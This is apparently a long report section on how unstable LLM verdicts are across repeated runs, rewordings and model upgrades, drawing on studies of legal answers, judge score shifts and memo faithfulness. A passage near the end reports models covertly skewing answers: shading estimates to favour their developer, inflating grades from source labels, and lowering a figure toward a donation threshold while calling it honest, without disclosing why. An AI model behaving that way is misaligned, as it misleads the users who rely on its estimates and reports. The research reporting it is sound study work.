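Interpreting the cap is harder because there are good arguments on both sides. The words "for any claim" suggest that each claim has its own cap. But setting the cap at a year's fees suggests a single annual limit, and a cap that grew with every claim would give the supplier little protection. Mik (2024) points out in *Caveat Lector* that many legal questions have more than one possible answer. A model can copy the clause correctly every time and still weigh these arguments differently from one run to the next.

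### Consistency on different kinds of legal work

The National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) describes a study that ran legal tasks 1,000 times each on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The settings were meant to make the answers as consistent as possible. The ranges below show the lowest and highest results among the four models.

| Type of task | Simpler tasks | Complex tasks |
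|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on legal knowledge | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| Analysis (applying legal principles to new facts) | 62–92% | 17–61% |
| Research (finding and citing authorities) | 21–75% | below 26% |

Finding a clause is probably closest to the first row, though the study did not test it. Reading the cap is closest to the second. The complex tasks had more and longer parts, as a full contract review does.

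Two answers counted as consistent if their conclusions and reasoning matched, even if their wording differed. For example, "No" and "Unenforceable" would count as the same answer to whether a clause is enforceable. Two memos that reached the same conclusion for different reasons would count as inconsistent, so a score of 17% doesn't mean that the conclusion changed in the other 83% of cases. The article doesn't explain who or what compared the reasoning, or whether the percentages compare pairs of runs or each run with the most common answer. Newer models have since replaced all four.

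### Five hundred cases that divided the judges

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, looked only at conclusions. They took 500 decisions of US federal appeals courts in which one judge dissented. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of arguments for each side, and changed the names to make the case harder for models to recognise. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro then chose which side should win. Each model answered every question 20 times at a temperature of zero, which does not guarantee identical answers, as an earlier section explained.

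Blair-Stanek and Van Durme called a question unstable if even one of the 20 answers differed from the rest.

| Model | Unstable questions | Possible range for how often two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 1–6% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 4–23% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 5–27% |

The last column is calculated from the middle one. Two runs picked at random disagree 10% of the time if a model's answers split 19 to 1, and about 53% of the time if they split 10 to 10. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the true figure is probably in the lower part of the range, because on many of their unstable questions only one or two answers differed from the rest.

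Only 24 questions were unstable for all three models, though that is more than the 11 or 12 expected by chance. A company therefore can't assume that one model will answer a contract question consistently just because another does.

All three models are now out of date. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also tested o1, a reasoning model, on 50 of the questions. It was unstable on 14 of them but was probably steadier than GPT-4o, even though its temperature was fixed at 1.

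Unlike the manufacturer's questions, these were all hard enough to divide a panel of judges, so routine contract questions should produce fewer changes. They also included few, if any, ordinary contract disputes, because most US contract law is state law and the dataset left out cases that were in federal court only because the parties came from different states. None of the 24 questions that were unstable for all three models is listed as a contract case.

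### How two colleagues can get opposite memos

A legal expert reviewed pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions on the same question, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The conclusions differed because the model had weighed the arguments differently. In one case, the question was whether a restriction on commercial speech went further than necessary. The model sometimes concluded that it did and sometimes that it did not, and the legal standard was vague enough to allow both.

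The same thing could happen with the supply contract. Suppose the model favours separate caps in 60% of runs, and two of the manufacturer's buyers each ask it once. There is a 48% chance that they get opposite readings. One memo might rely on the words "any claim" and the other on the annual fee. Both memos would be sensible and quote the clause correctly, so neither buyer would have reason to suspect that the other's was different.

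### Rewording a question about insurance cover

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on whether an insurance policy covered a loss in 138 scenarios based on real policies. In one scenario, a car owner's policy covered "car accessories", and the models had to decide whether that included a damaged GPS system. Each scenario came with nine versions of the question. Some reversed "yes or no" to "no or yes", some asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, and others offered options A and B in different orders.

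Models gave the same verdict on all nine versions of a scenario in only 9 of the 2,070 model-scenario pairs. That number makes the problem look worse than it is, because one different answer out of nine was enough to count as inconsistent. GPT-4 gave the same verdict all nine times on only five of the 138 scenarios, but at least seven of its nine answers matched on 125 of them. About 18% of its answers differed from its majority verdict for the scenario.

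Some versions were also confusing. One asked whether the model disagreed that the customer was *not* covered, which people find hard to follow too. Across all the models, the plain yes-or-no question produced a minority answer 188 times, while asking whether the model disagreed that the customer was covered produced one 1,256 times. But even without the four most troublesome versions, only a third of the scenarios got unanimous answers.

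A model can also be consistent because its answers don't depend on the facts. Three models gave the same answer to the plain question in all 138 scenarios, so those answers would not have helped distinguish a covered loss from an uncovered one.

Purushothama and colleagues compared the models' answers with those of more than 1,300 people. GPT-4 came closest to the human majority, but it matched that majority only 83% of the time, even with the probability cutoff that best fit the human answers. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority 61% of the time. In one scenario, an artist's bathtub cracked and leaked paint, and her policy covered water damage from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured cover, but only 17% of people did.

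Most of the models were small or had little training beyond predicting text and following instructions. Newer ones seem to do better. According to Purushothama and colleagues, a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues found that GPT-5's answers were relatively steady under rewording when it reasoned first, but still did not closely match people's. *Speaking of Language* (2026), an overview that draws on the same follow-up, reports that leading models are less sensitive to wording than smaller ones but sometimes give implausible yes-or-no answers.

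### Small changes in real disputes

*Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) tested models on disputes that had reached the courts. In one dispute, a prenuptial agreement measured the length of the marriage up to the date either spouse filed for divorce. The wife had filed, withdrawn the filing, and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted.

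GPT-3.5's answer depended on how its sentence began. It was twice as likely to write "first" as "second" in "the ___ filing", but five times as likely to write "second" as "first" in "the date of the ___ filing". Asking it to choose option A or B did not help, because it chose A about 91% of the time whichever filing A stood for. Claude 3 Sonnet did much the same. But Claude 3 Opus, a more capable model, favoured the second filing in both option orders, with probabilities of 90% and 100%.

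GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were less sensitive to the order of the options, but the parties' names affected both models. GPT-4 Turbo had an 18% probability of committing immediately to the second filing when Jennie filed for divorce from Mark, and 49% when the names were swapped. In the remaining cases, it mostly hedged. Both models are old, but a company could run the same check on a current one by swapping the buyer's and supplier's names without changing their roles in the contract.

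A model's answer to one question can affect its answer to the next. In an insurance case, a contractor's policy covered "landscaping", and a judge asked ChatGPT what the word meant and then whether it included installing an in-ground trampoline. ChatGPT answered yes. Grimmelmann and colleagues put the same two questions to GPT-3.5, and it answered no. When its definition ended the list of examples with "other features", the model was three times as likely to include the trampoline as to exclude it. Similarly, if a manufacturer asks for a summary of the contract before asking about the cap, the wording of the summary could affect the answer about the cap.

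### When models share the same mistake

In *Contract MadLibs*, Hoffman describes a draft study with Yonathan Arbel in which models had to work out a missing contract term from the rest of the document. They chose from four answers, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. On 119 commercial contracts from 2025 and 2026, leading models were right 87% of the time. Accuracy was at least 95% for promissory notes and credit agreements, which tend to follow templates, but only 61% for indemnification clauses, which determine who pays for certain losses.

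All six models got the same five contracts wrong, and all five reversed the usual market arrangement. In an earlier part of the study, models were right 88% of the time when they could see the contract and 68% of the time when they couldn't. Much of their success therefore came from knowing what such contracts usually contain. Accuracy fell to 60% on contracts rewritten to favour the other side.

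This matters for exposure because companies often negotiate hardest over who bears a loss. If supply contracts usually have a single cap for all claims, a model might read the manufacturer's clause that way even if the parties had agreed on separate caps. Asking a second model might not help, because it could have learned the same pattern. Hoffman and Arbel did not measure how often a model repeated its own answer. Their models also had to recover terms that the parties had written down, whereas the parties to a contract with an ambiguous cap may never have agreed on what it meant.

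### The same calculation, but different advice

The closest evidence on money concerns whether to break a contract. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner summarises a 2025 working paper that he wrote with Matthew Krzus at Filevine, a legal technology company. They collected 158,388 pieces of advice from five AI systems about a party to a contract who had a more profitable offer elsewhere and could fully compensate the other side for its loss. Every model correctly calculated that breaking the contract became worthwhile at about $2,001.

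GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time, a Gemini Pro model 71.3%, and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9%. The models agreed about the money, so the difference may come from how much weight they gave to keeping a promise. If one colleague used GPT-5 and another used Claude Opus 4.1, they would get opposite advice about 96% of the time, but a company that used only GPT-5 would see no variation in this test.

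Telling the models to act as the client's attorney also changed some models' advice, in different directions. Claude Opus 4.1 recommended breaking the contract 24.4 percentage points more often, Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended it 21 points less often, and GPT-5's rate did not change. A buyer who adds "you are our lawyer" to the prompt may therefore get a different recommendation on the same facts.

None of these studies measured how much a model's dollar estimate of a company's contract exposure changes when someone repeats or rewords the question. Rizner and Krzus gave the models enough information to calculate a threshold, but the manufacturer's model would first have to estimate the size of each loss and the chance of a dispute. If the model raised its estimate of that chance from 5% to 20%, the expected loss would quadruple, even if the model read the cap the same way and did the arithmetic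 correctly.

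## What happens to verdicts when the model version changes?

A company can get different verdicts from the same escalation prompt because a different model may now be answering it. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on some tasks.

### How a version changes under a company

Providers sell many models under dated names, each of which normally refers to one fixed version. A company that wants steady verdicts can use the dated name, but only until the provider retires the model. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, customers get at least 60 days' notice before a model is retired, and requests to it then fail. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which both Lau and Ayyagari tested, stopped working on 30 November 2026, 14 months after the date in its name. Claude Opus 4.5 is due to stop on 22 January 2027. Its recommended replacement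 is Opus 5.5, so a company that follows the advice skips four versions.

OpenAI has scheduled GPT-5 and o3 to shut down on 11 December 2026, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. Its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. But it announced the January shutdowns only three months ahead.

These retirements are hard to miss. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned customers of its workflow software that automations using two older Claude models would fail until someone chose a replacement. Google, by contrast, has automatically sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December 2026, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements. A company that missed the notice may be getting answers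 from a different model without realizing it.

Planning for such a change is difficult. On 18 September, Google said that the Gemini 2.5 models "are not deprecated", and about six weeks later it announced the switch. In June, Google's *Gemini deprecations* had recommended a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro as the replacement for 2.5 Pro, so any company that prepared by testing the preview tested the wrong model. The same page lists only the earliest possible shutdown dates.

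Some model names are designed to switch to newer models automatically. OpenAI's *Changelog* says "chat-latest" points to the latest model available in ChatGPT, and that it switched to a new version on 6 August and again on 7 October. OpenAI recommends other models for companies' own software. Google Cloud also has names that switch to each new stable version.

A provider can also change a model without changing its name. On 25 September, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna process images, and advised customers to rerun their tests if they send images. A manufacturer that uploads a scan of its supply contract might get a different exposure rating after such a fix.

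Finally, a team may upgrade by choice because a new model is cheaper or better. Whatever the reason for the switch, the settings often change too. Some newer models don't accept a temperature setting, and Google's move from Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.8 Flash also removes the settings that control randomness. A team that ran the old model at a temperature of zero may be unable to run the new one the same way. If it compares the two models' verdicts, some of the difference may come from the settings.

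### Three ways that scores can change

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-AS-A-JUDGE VERSION SHIFT*, distinguish three kinds of change in a judge's scores. The table below illustrates each kind with invented scores for six sales leads. The sales team calls every lead that scores 7 or more.

| Lead | Old version | All scores shift | Order changes | Scores bunch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 10 | 6 | 7 |
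| Q | 8 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| R | 7 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| S | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| T | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| U | 3 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| **Leads to call** | P, Q, R | P, Q, R, S | Q, S, T | P, Q, R, S, T |

When all scores shift by one point, the team calls one lead too many, but raising the cutoff to 8 restores the old list. When the order changes, no new cutoff can restore it. The average score is still 6.3 and the team still calls three leads, so its weekly totals look normal, but two of the three leads are different. When the scores bunch together, the model has almost stopped distinguishing between leads. If the team has time for only three calls, it has to choose arbitrarily among the five tied leads.

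Zhang and Yang describe a score with the formula

score = g(w · z + b)

Here z is the model's assessment of a case on each criterion, w is the weight of each criterion, and b is a constant that raises or lowers every total. The function g converts the total into a score. Changing b alone shifts all the scores, while changing the relative weights can reverse the order of two cases. If g becomes nearly flat, very different totals get the same score.

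Suppose a model rates Lead A at 8 for urgency and 3 for deal size, and Lead B at 3 and 9. If the old version weights urgency at 0.7 and deal size at 0.3, A scores 6.5 and B scores 4.8. If the new version changes the weights to 0.4 and 0.6, A falls to 5.0 and B rises to 6.6. The two versions can give each lead the same ratings and still recommend different leads.

Two leads with the same old score can also get different new scores when the weights change. No formula that converts old scores into new ones can reproduce this, because it would give both leads the same new score. Real models may not combine criteria as a simple weighted sum, and the researchers use that sum to classify changes, not to measure a model's actual weights.

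### Three upgrades on the same proposals

Zhang and Yang tested whether newer models are stricter, as companies might expect. They used three pairs of open models, whose exact versions they could keep fixed: Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2. The models scored research proposals based on machine-learning papers submitted to conferences between 2022 and 2026. Human reviewers had already rated these papers and identified their weaknesses. The full set contained 348 proposals, and the study used 14,882 model calls, including later checks on hosted models. Zhang and Yang fixed their plans before each stage.

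Of the 348 proposals, 48 were an anchor set, a fixed group that both versions score so that their results can be compared. The anchor set had 12 sound proposals, 12 flawed ones and a natural mix of 24. The other 300 proposals formed a larger pool. The first two results columns in the table use standard deviations, which measure how widely the scores spread.

| Upgrade | Change in average score (pool) | Gap between sound and flawed proposals (anchors) | Share of the old top 30% replaced (pool) |
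|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 before, 3.17 after | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter | 1.00 before, 3.92 after | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 before, 0.24 after | 59% |

The newer models were not consistently stricter. Qwen became more lenient by about the same amount on the anchors (0.31) as on the pool. Gemma became 0.30 stricter on the anchors, but its change on the pool was too small to distinguish from zero.

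The last column is the one that would matter most to a sales team that calls only its best leads. If the new version had picked its top 30% at random, it would have replaced about 70% of the old selection. Replacing 37% to 59% is therefore a large change, but part of it comes from ordinary variation between runs. The models scored each pool proposal at a temperature of 0.6, so even the same version would not select exactly the same proposals twice. Zhang and Yang measured this by running every version over the pool a second time:

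| Upgrade | Replaced when the old version ran twice | Replaced when the new version ran twice | Extra change from the upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 24% | 29% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 24% | 11% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 38% | 3% | 14 points |

The extra change is measured relative to the average of the two repeat figures. It comes from a second set of comparisons, in which the upgrades replaced 34% to 52% of the selection, so it doesn't match the 37% to 59% above. In that set, repeating the same version would produce about two-thirds as much change as the upgrade did for Qwen, but only about a third as much for Gemma. A company that compares one run of the old model with one run of the new could therefore blame the upgrade for changes it would have seen anyway.

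#### A small average change that hid a large one

The average score Gemma gave the pool barely changed between versions 3 and 4 because shifts in opposite directions cancelled out. Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on the third of the proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, but 0.20 more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 more lenient on the top third.

This was probably an improvement. Of the six open models, Gemma 4's scores correlated most strongly with the reviewers' soundness ratings (0.59, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the others). But even if a new version is better, a company that mixed leads scored by the old and new versions would be comparing scores that meant different things.

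#### Specific reasons, identical scores

Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals in the pool the same score. Its software was working normally, and all 252 responses the researchers checked contained a readable score. The written reasons were specific to each proposal and shared very little wording.

The model still had some ability to tell good proposals from bad ones, but it had trouble turning its assessment into a number. In a separate test, when asked to list defects without giving a score, it listed an average of 8.75 for the flawed anchors and 8.0 for the sound ones. Its predecessor had listed slightly more for the sound ones.

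Changing the temperature did not help, and rewording the prompt helped only partly. On the anchors, the rewording reduced the share of proposals with the most common score from about 90% to between 50% and 73%, depending on the temperature. The same rewording had little effect on Mistral Small 3.1. A prompt that a company has tested thoroughly on one version can therefore fail on the next, even though different wording would have worked better.

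The failure also depended on the task. When the same two Mistral versions reviewed 48 pieces of code, the new one was much more lenient (by 0.79 standard deviations), but its scores did not bunch. Qwen's average score on code hardly changed. A company that had checked a new model on support tickets would still need to check it on sales leads.

#### The same facts do not restore the old scores

The two versions' scores may differ because the newer model has more information about the subject. If so, giving both versions the same facts should bring their scores closer together. Zhang and Yang added identical lists of neutral facts to the prompts for the Qwen and Gemma pairs. On average, the gap between versions shrank by only 0.06 standard deviations, which is too little to distinguish from zero. Lists of irrelevant facts changed the gap at least as much, so the small effect probably came from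 adding a list, whatever it contained.

This does not rule out every difference in knowledge. The lists covered only about 5% of the defects reviewers had identified, so both versions could still have disagreed about the facts that mattered most. Descriptions of the actual defects covered 29% and narrowed the gap between the Qwen versions, but not between the Mistral ones. The researchers did not test lists written by experts.

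Versions may also differ in what they treat as important. When a proposal's score changed by at least one point, another model compared the old and new versions' reasons. In 46% of these cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral, the two versions made essentially the same assessment but gave it a different score. In most of the other cases, they cited different defects. No person checked the comparisons, so the percentages are uncertain, but they suggest that adding the same facts to a support ticket would not be enough to keep its verdict the same after an upgrade. The study did not test whether a written escalation policy would do better.

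### Two upgrades of hosted models

Most companies use hosted models, which a provider can change without notice. Zhang and Yang therefore repeated part of the test on two dated versions from OpenAI, GPT-5.4 from March 2026 and GPT-5.5 from April. GPT-5.5 scored the 48 anchors 0.45 standard deviations lower than GPT-5.4 did, and the average fell from 5.96 to 5.25. With a cutoff of 6, 12.5% of the proposals passed with one version and failed with the other.

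The change was larger than it appeared on the anchors. On 220 other proposals, GPT-5.5 was 0.73 standard deviations stricter, and the versions put 33% of them on opposite sides of the cutoff. A support team that escalated every ticket scoring 6 or more could notice a change like this in its weekly totals, because a stricter model would score fewer tickets that high.

Teams that rank cases would be less affected. GPT-5.5 replaced 27% of the cases in GPT-5.4's top 30%, but two runs of GPT-5.5 also differed on 18%, so the upgrade added about nine percentage points. The study doesn't report how often decisions at the cutoff differ between runs of the same model, but some of the 33% must also be variation between runs.

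DeepSeek's V4 Pro, in contrast, was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than its cheaper V4 Flash on the same anchors and prompt. Knowing that a model is newer or more capable is therefore not enough to predict whether it will be harsher or more lenient. Switching to another company's model can change verdicts even more. Among pairs of open models from different companies, switching replaced 40% to 77% of the old model's top 30%. At the upper end, the overlap is no better than picking at random.

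### Why a better model may not be a better judge

A company willing to accept changed verdicts in return for better ones can't assume that an upgrade will provide them. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* compared two kinds of upgrade on four sets of human-labeled cases. One was moving to a larger model in the Qwen3 family, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters. The other was moving through four successive releases from the Chinese company MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7.

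The only step that clearly improved accuracy was from the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to the 4-billion-parameter version. It raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7% on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading comparisons. Accuracy also improved on a sample from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies. On PandaLM, a broader set of comparisons, the largest Qwen3 model scored slightly lower than the smallest (76.9% versus 77.9%).

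None of the nine comparisons between neighbouring MiniMax releases showed a significant change, and the largest difference was 2.2 percentage points. No model was best on all four sets, so the best model may depend on the kind of judgment.

The MiniMax tests compare accuracy, which can stay the same even when individual verdicts change. Cicek and colleagues' comparison of GPT-3.5 with GPT-5 mini also doesn't show how many verdicts changed between the models, only how consistent each model was.

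The order of the options affected better judges less, but it still changed some of their verdicts. Reversing the order on LLMBar changed 32% of the smallest Qwen3 model's verdicts and 11.7% to 14.7% of those from the MiniMax releases. The newest release, M2.7, was at the top of that range, so a salesperson who upgraded to it would still need to compare the two leads in both orders.

### Testing a new version before switching

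Zhang and Yang propose testing a new version on an anchor set before it makes any decisions that matter. The test takes about 200 calls and asks three questions in order:

| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Have the scores bunched? | More than half of the cases get the same score, or the gap between good and bad cases is below 0.30 standard deviations | Withhold the new version |
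| Has the order changed? | The two versions' rankings agree less than either version's rankings agree between repeated runs | Rescore the old cases with the new version, or keep the old version |
| Have all the scores shifted? | More than 10% of the cases move across the cutoff | Calibrate, by converting the old scores to the new scale |

The order matters because calibration can't fix the other two problems. On the Gemma pool, every conversion fitted to 40 anchors predicted the new scores less accurately than the unchanged old scores did. Even for Qwen, where most of the change was a shift, the best conversion reduced the average error only from 0.83 to 0.81 points. Calibration worked better for decisions at a cutoff, reducing disagreement between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 from 33% to 19% on the larger pool.

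The thresholds are a proposal. Zhang and Yang chose them by convention and wrote them down formally after seeing part of their data. They then applied them to the GPT and DeepSeek pairs, which they had not used to set the thresholds. The test indicated calibration for both pairs, but they checked its benefit only for the GPT pair.

The second question also poses a problem. In all three open-model upgrades, the two versions' rankings agreed less with each other than with their own repeats. The same was true of the GPT pair on the anchors. Following the table literally would therefore mean rescoring for Qwen and GPT, although the researchers treat both as cases for calibration. Their checks on hosted models used only the thresholds for bunching and for changes at the cutoff. A company using the test would have to decide for itself how much reordering to accept.

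About 24 anchors were enough when a model was working properly, provided they included both clearly good and clearly bad cases. When the researchers picked eight anchors at random, 62% of the samples could not be used to test the gap between good and bad cases. Results close to a threshold need more data. For the GPT pair, disagreement at the cutoff was 12.5% on the anchors, just above the 10% limit, but 33% on the pool.

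None of these studies tested support tickets, sales leads or contracts, where verdicts could change much more or much less. The support team could build its own anchor set from 12 tickets that the manager certainly would escalate, 12 that the manager certainly would not, and 24 ordinary ones. The ordinary tickets are essential because the other two groups contain no close cases.

The team's prompt calls for a yes or no, which gives the team less to compare than a score would. The team could run each ticket several times on both versions and compare how often each version recommends escalating. It would have to collect the old version's answers before the provider retires the model, and Anthropic's minimum notice is 60 days.

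## Why can a reader not tell a considered verdict from a chance one?

A team lead who reads one memo about the support ticket can't tell how likely the model was to reach that verdict. A model that recommends escalation in 98% of runs can write the same memo as one that recommends it in 55%.

### How much one memo reveals

Suppose the team lead knows that the model leans toward escalating this kind of ticket, but not how strongly. The ticket is equally likely to be firm (98% of runs recommend escalation) or close (55% do). If one memo recommends escalation, the chance that the ticket is firm is

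0.98 / (0.98 + 0.55) = 0.64

The memo has raised that chance only from 50% to 64%. Three runs that all recommend escalation would raise it to 85%.

These figures assume that the team lead knows which way the model leans. If it is equally likely to lean either way, the lead cannot tell from a single memo how firmly it leans, because every run produces some verdict.

| What the team lead sees | Chance of a firm ticket, lean known | Chance of a firm ticket, lean unknown |
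|---|---|---|
| One memo | 64% | 50% |
| Three memos that agree | 85% | 79% |
| Five memos that agree | 95% | 93% |
| Two memos that disagree | 7% | 7% |

One disagreement reveals more than several agreements, and even five matching memos test only one wording of the prompt.

The starting figure matters too. If nine tickets in ten were firm, the chance after one memo would be 94%, up from 90% before it. Current models do repeat most of their verdicts. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) had five LLM judges from 2026 choose the better of two answers to users' questions. Given the identical prompt again, the judges repeated between 90.7% (Claude Haiku 5.5) and 98.2% (GPT-6.1 Sol) of their verdicts. A reader who assumes that a single memo's verdict is steady will therefore usually be right, except on close cases.

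### Two memos on the same ticket

The text of a memo doesn't supply the missing information. Here are two invented memos about the failed invoice export:

> Escalate today. This is the customer's third report of the same failure in two weeks, so the normal support process is not working. Her subscription is up for renewal in seven weeks, and she is already looking at alternatives. An account worth $10,800 a year justifies an hour of the manager's time.

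> Do not escalate today. The customer can still export her invoices using a workaround. The renewal is seven weeks away, which leaves time for a proper fix. Involving the manager now would add a meeting without solving the problem any sooner.

Both memos are specific and get the facts about the ticket right. The first cites the renewal date as a reason for urgency, and the second cites it as a reason to wait. A model can find good reasons for either verdict, as it could with the supply contract's cap. The details show that the model used the ticket, but not that it would reach the same verdict again. Mistral Small 3.2, for example, wrote specific reasons for each research proposal but gave nearly all of them the same score.

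A one-sided memo can also leave out points that the model would list if someone asked. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), LLM judges listed the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict. Some claims had conflicting evidence, and judges could answer "conflicting". When a judge chose one side anyway, its list usually included evidence for the other. Two open models listed such evidence less often, in 27 of 58 cases and 13 of 37.

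### Do the reasons show what produced the verdict?

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it identifies all the factors that caused a decision and correctly describes how they worked together. A memo can be accurate about the ticket and still be unfaithful, for example if the word "need" in the question changed the verdict and the memo mentions only the workaround.

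Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, measured how steady verdicts and reasons are separately. Shergadwala works at Workday, which makes software for human resources departments. Four models judged whether AI-written performance reviews and career statements followed their instructions, with 90 runs per text at a temperature of zero. On average, a model repeated its yes-or-no verdict more than 99% of the time. Its reasons were much less steady on some instructions:

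| Instruction | Share of runs giving the most common reason |
|---|---|
| Use no more than 200 words | 19% |
| Make the career vision action-oriented | 35% |
| Use a constructive tone | 71% |
| Write a punchy slogan | 83% |
| Include at least two project examples | 96% |

A judge might pass the same review on length every time but count 185 words in one run and 192 in another. The figures for tone and style may be too low because the software that grouped the reasons was strict and may have separated some that differed only in wording. The models, which include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also fairly old. Still, the word counts show that a model can keep its verdict while changing the evidence for it, so comparing the reasons in two memos is a poor way to tell whether the verdict is steady.

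*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tests whether models' explanations follow irrelevant information. Five small open models compared two summaries of a document. In most tests, both summaries were paraphrases by the same model. The researchers added labels stating which summary came from a language model and which from older software, then changed the labels but not the texts. Even when the verdict stayed the same, Mistral 7B's explanation matched the label about 43% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B's did so 25% to 35% of the time. The other three models' explanations rarely did. The paper also reports that explanations for unchanged verdicts differed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is hard to believe because two unrelated texts would score about 0.5 by its formula. It gives no confidence intervals.

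Newer models can also leave out what influenced their answers. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that the AI bubble would pop. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the user was considering investing in Anthropic, its developer, than in OpenAI. Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely admitted that it had affected the estimate. GPT models did not show this bias. In a grading test, both Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents gave higher scores to answers labelled as coming from more capable models, although one model had written them all. The agents mostly gave no sign in their reports that the labels had affected the scores.

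In one of Betley and colleagues' more artificial tests, the user asked how many spots all living giraffes have, and added that a good cause would get a donation if the estimate did not exceed 40 million. In the summary of its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while repeatedly describing the estimate as honest. A Qwen model openly discussed aiming for the donation in its reasoning. The researchers developed most of their tests on Claude models, so the results can't be used to rank companies, and many of the biases were small. But a salesperson who reads a detailed calculation of a lead's value could face the same problem, because each assumption can look reasonable even if something else influenced the total.

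Results vary widely in other research. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning models disclosed their use of a hint in only 1% to 20% of cases. It also cites Young (2026), who found faithfulness between 39.7% and 89.9% across 12 open models. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), earlier work suggests that faithfulness depends on the task and the particular chain of reasoning as well as the model. A company therefore can't rely on a single published figure for its model.

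#### Testing a reason by removing it

A better test is to edit the prompt and run it again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, did this with thousands of model behaviours. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 runs. The function's inputs were misleadingly named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 runs, so the names had evidently caused most of the errors.

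The team lead could run the ticket several times with the workaround and several times with it deleted. If "do not escalate" is just as common without it, the workaround probably did not decide the verdict, even if the memo gave it as the reason.

Predicting the result from the text is harder. Karvonen and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 whether particular edits would change another model's behaviour. Tools that read the other model's internal activity did not make Claude's predictions better than those it could make from the conversation alone. The researchers also filtered out behaviours that changed with minor rewording for no apparent reason, because they did not expect anyone to be able to predict them. Verdicts on close cases may often change in the same way.

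### What makes an answer convincing

If the reasons don't reveal how steady a verdict is, readers may judge it by how well it reads. Lukassen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues, in which fake references and rich formatting influenced both human and model judges, and a 2023 study by Saito and colleagues, in which models favoured longer answers more than people did. Both studies concern which answer a reader prefers, so they don't show whether a manager could tell a firm verdict from a close one.

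More recent experiments use models as the readers. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 models judged whether answers were correct. Adding a plausible explanation to a wrong answer lowered their rejection rate by an average of 12.7 percentage points. Explanations written to persuade had almost the same effect (12.5 points) as ordinary ones. The share of wrong answers that the models called "definitely incorrect" fell from 26.9% to between 16.5% and 18.7%, depending on the type of explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna instead rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation.

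Length and confident wording can also affect model readers. When Tapwal and colleagues padded one of two summaries with redundant text, the share of verdicts favouring it rose by 4 to 11 points. Rewriting a summary in a more assertive tone had a similar effect. But they tested small, older models. In Lukassen and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured padding, while all five judges from 2026 penalised it. People may react differently from both the older and newer models, so these results are only weak evidence about how a manager reads a memo.

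### Asking for a confidence figure

Asking a model how confident it is may not show whether its verdict is steady, because the model generates that number as more text, after a verdict and rationale that already point one way. A model that recommends escalation in 55% of runs could therefore report 90% confidence both in a memo that recommends escalation and in one that recommends against it.

In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini choose the better of two answers for 100 prompts and state their confidence, which was always between 70 and 100. The models then reversed 49% of their verdicts when faced with a challenge that favoured the answer they had rejected. The confidence figures varied too little to help identify which verdicts would reverse.

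When the researchers repeated the identical prompt, only two of 200 verdicts changed, which is compatible with the models' high confidence. But that confidence did not predict how the models would respond to a challenge. Confidence fell in 81% of the reversals, and by 4.9 points on average across all of them, but the drop came with the reversal and so could not warn a reader in advance.

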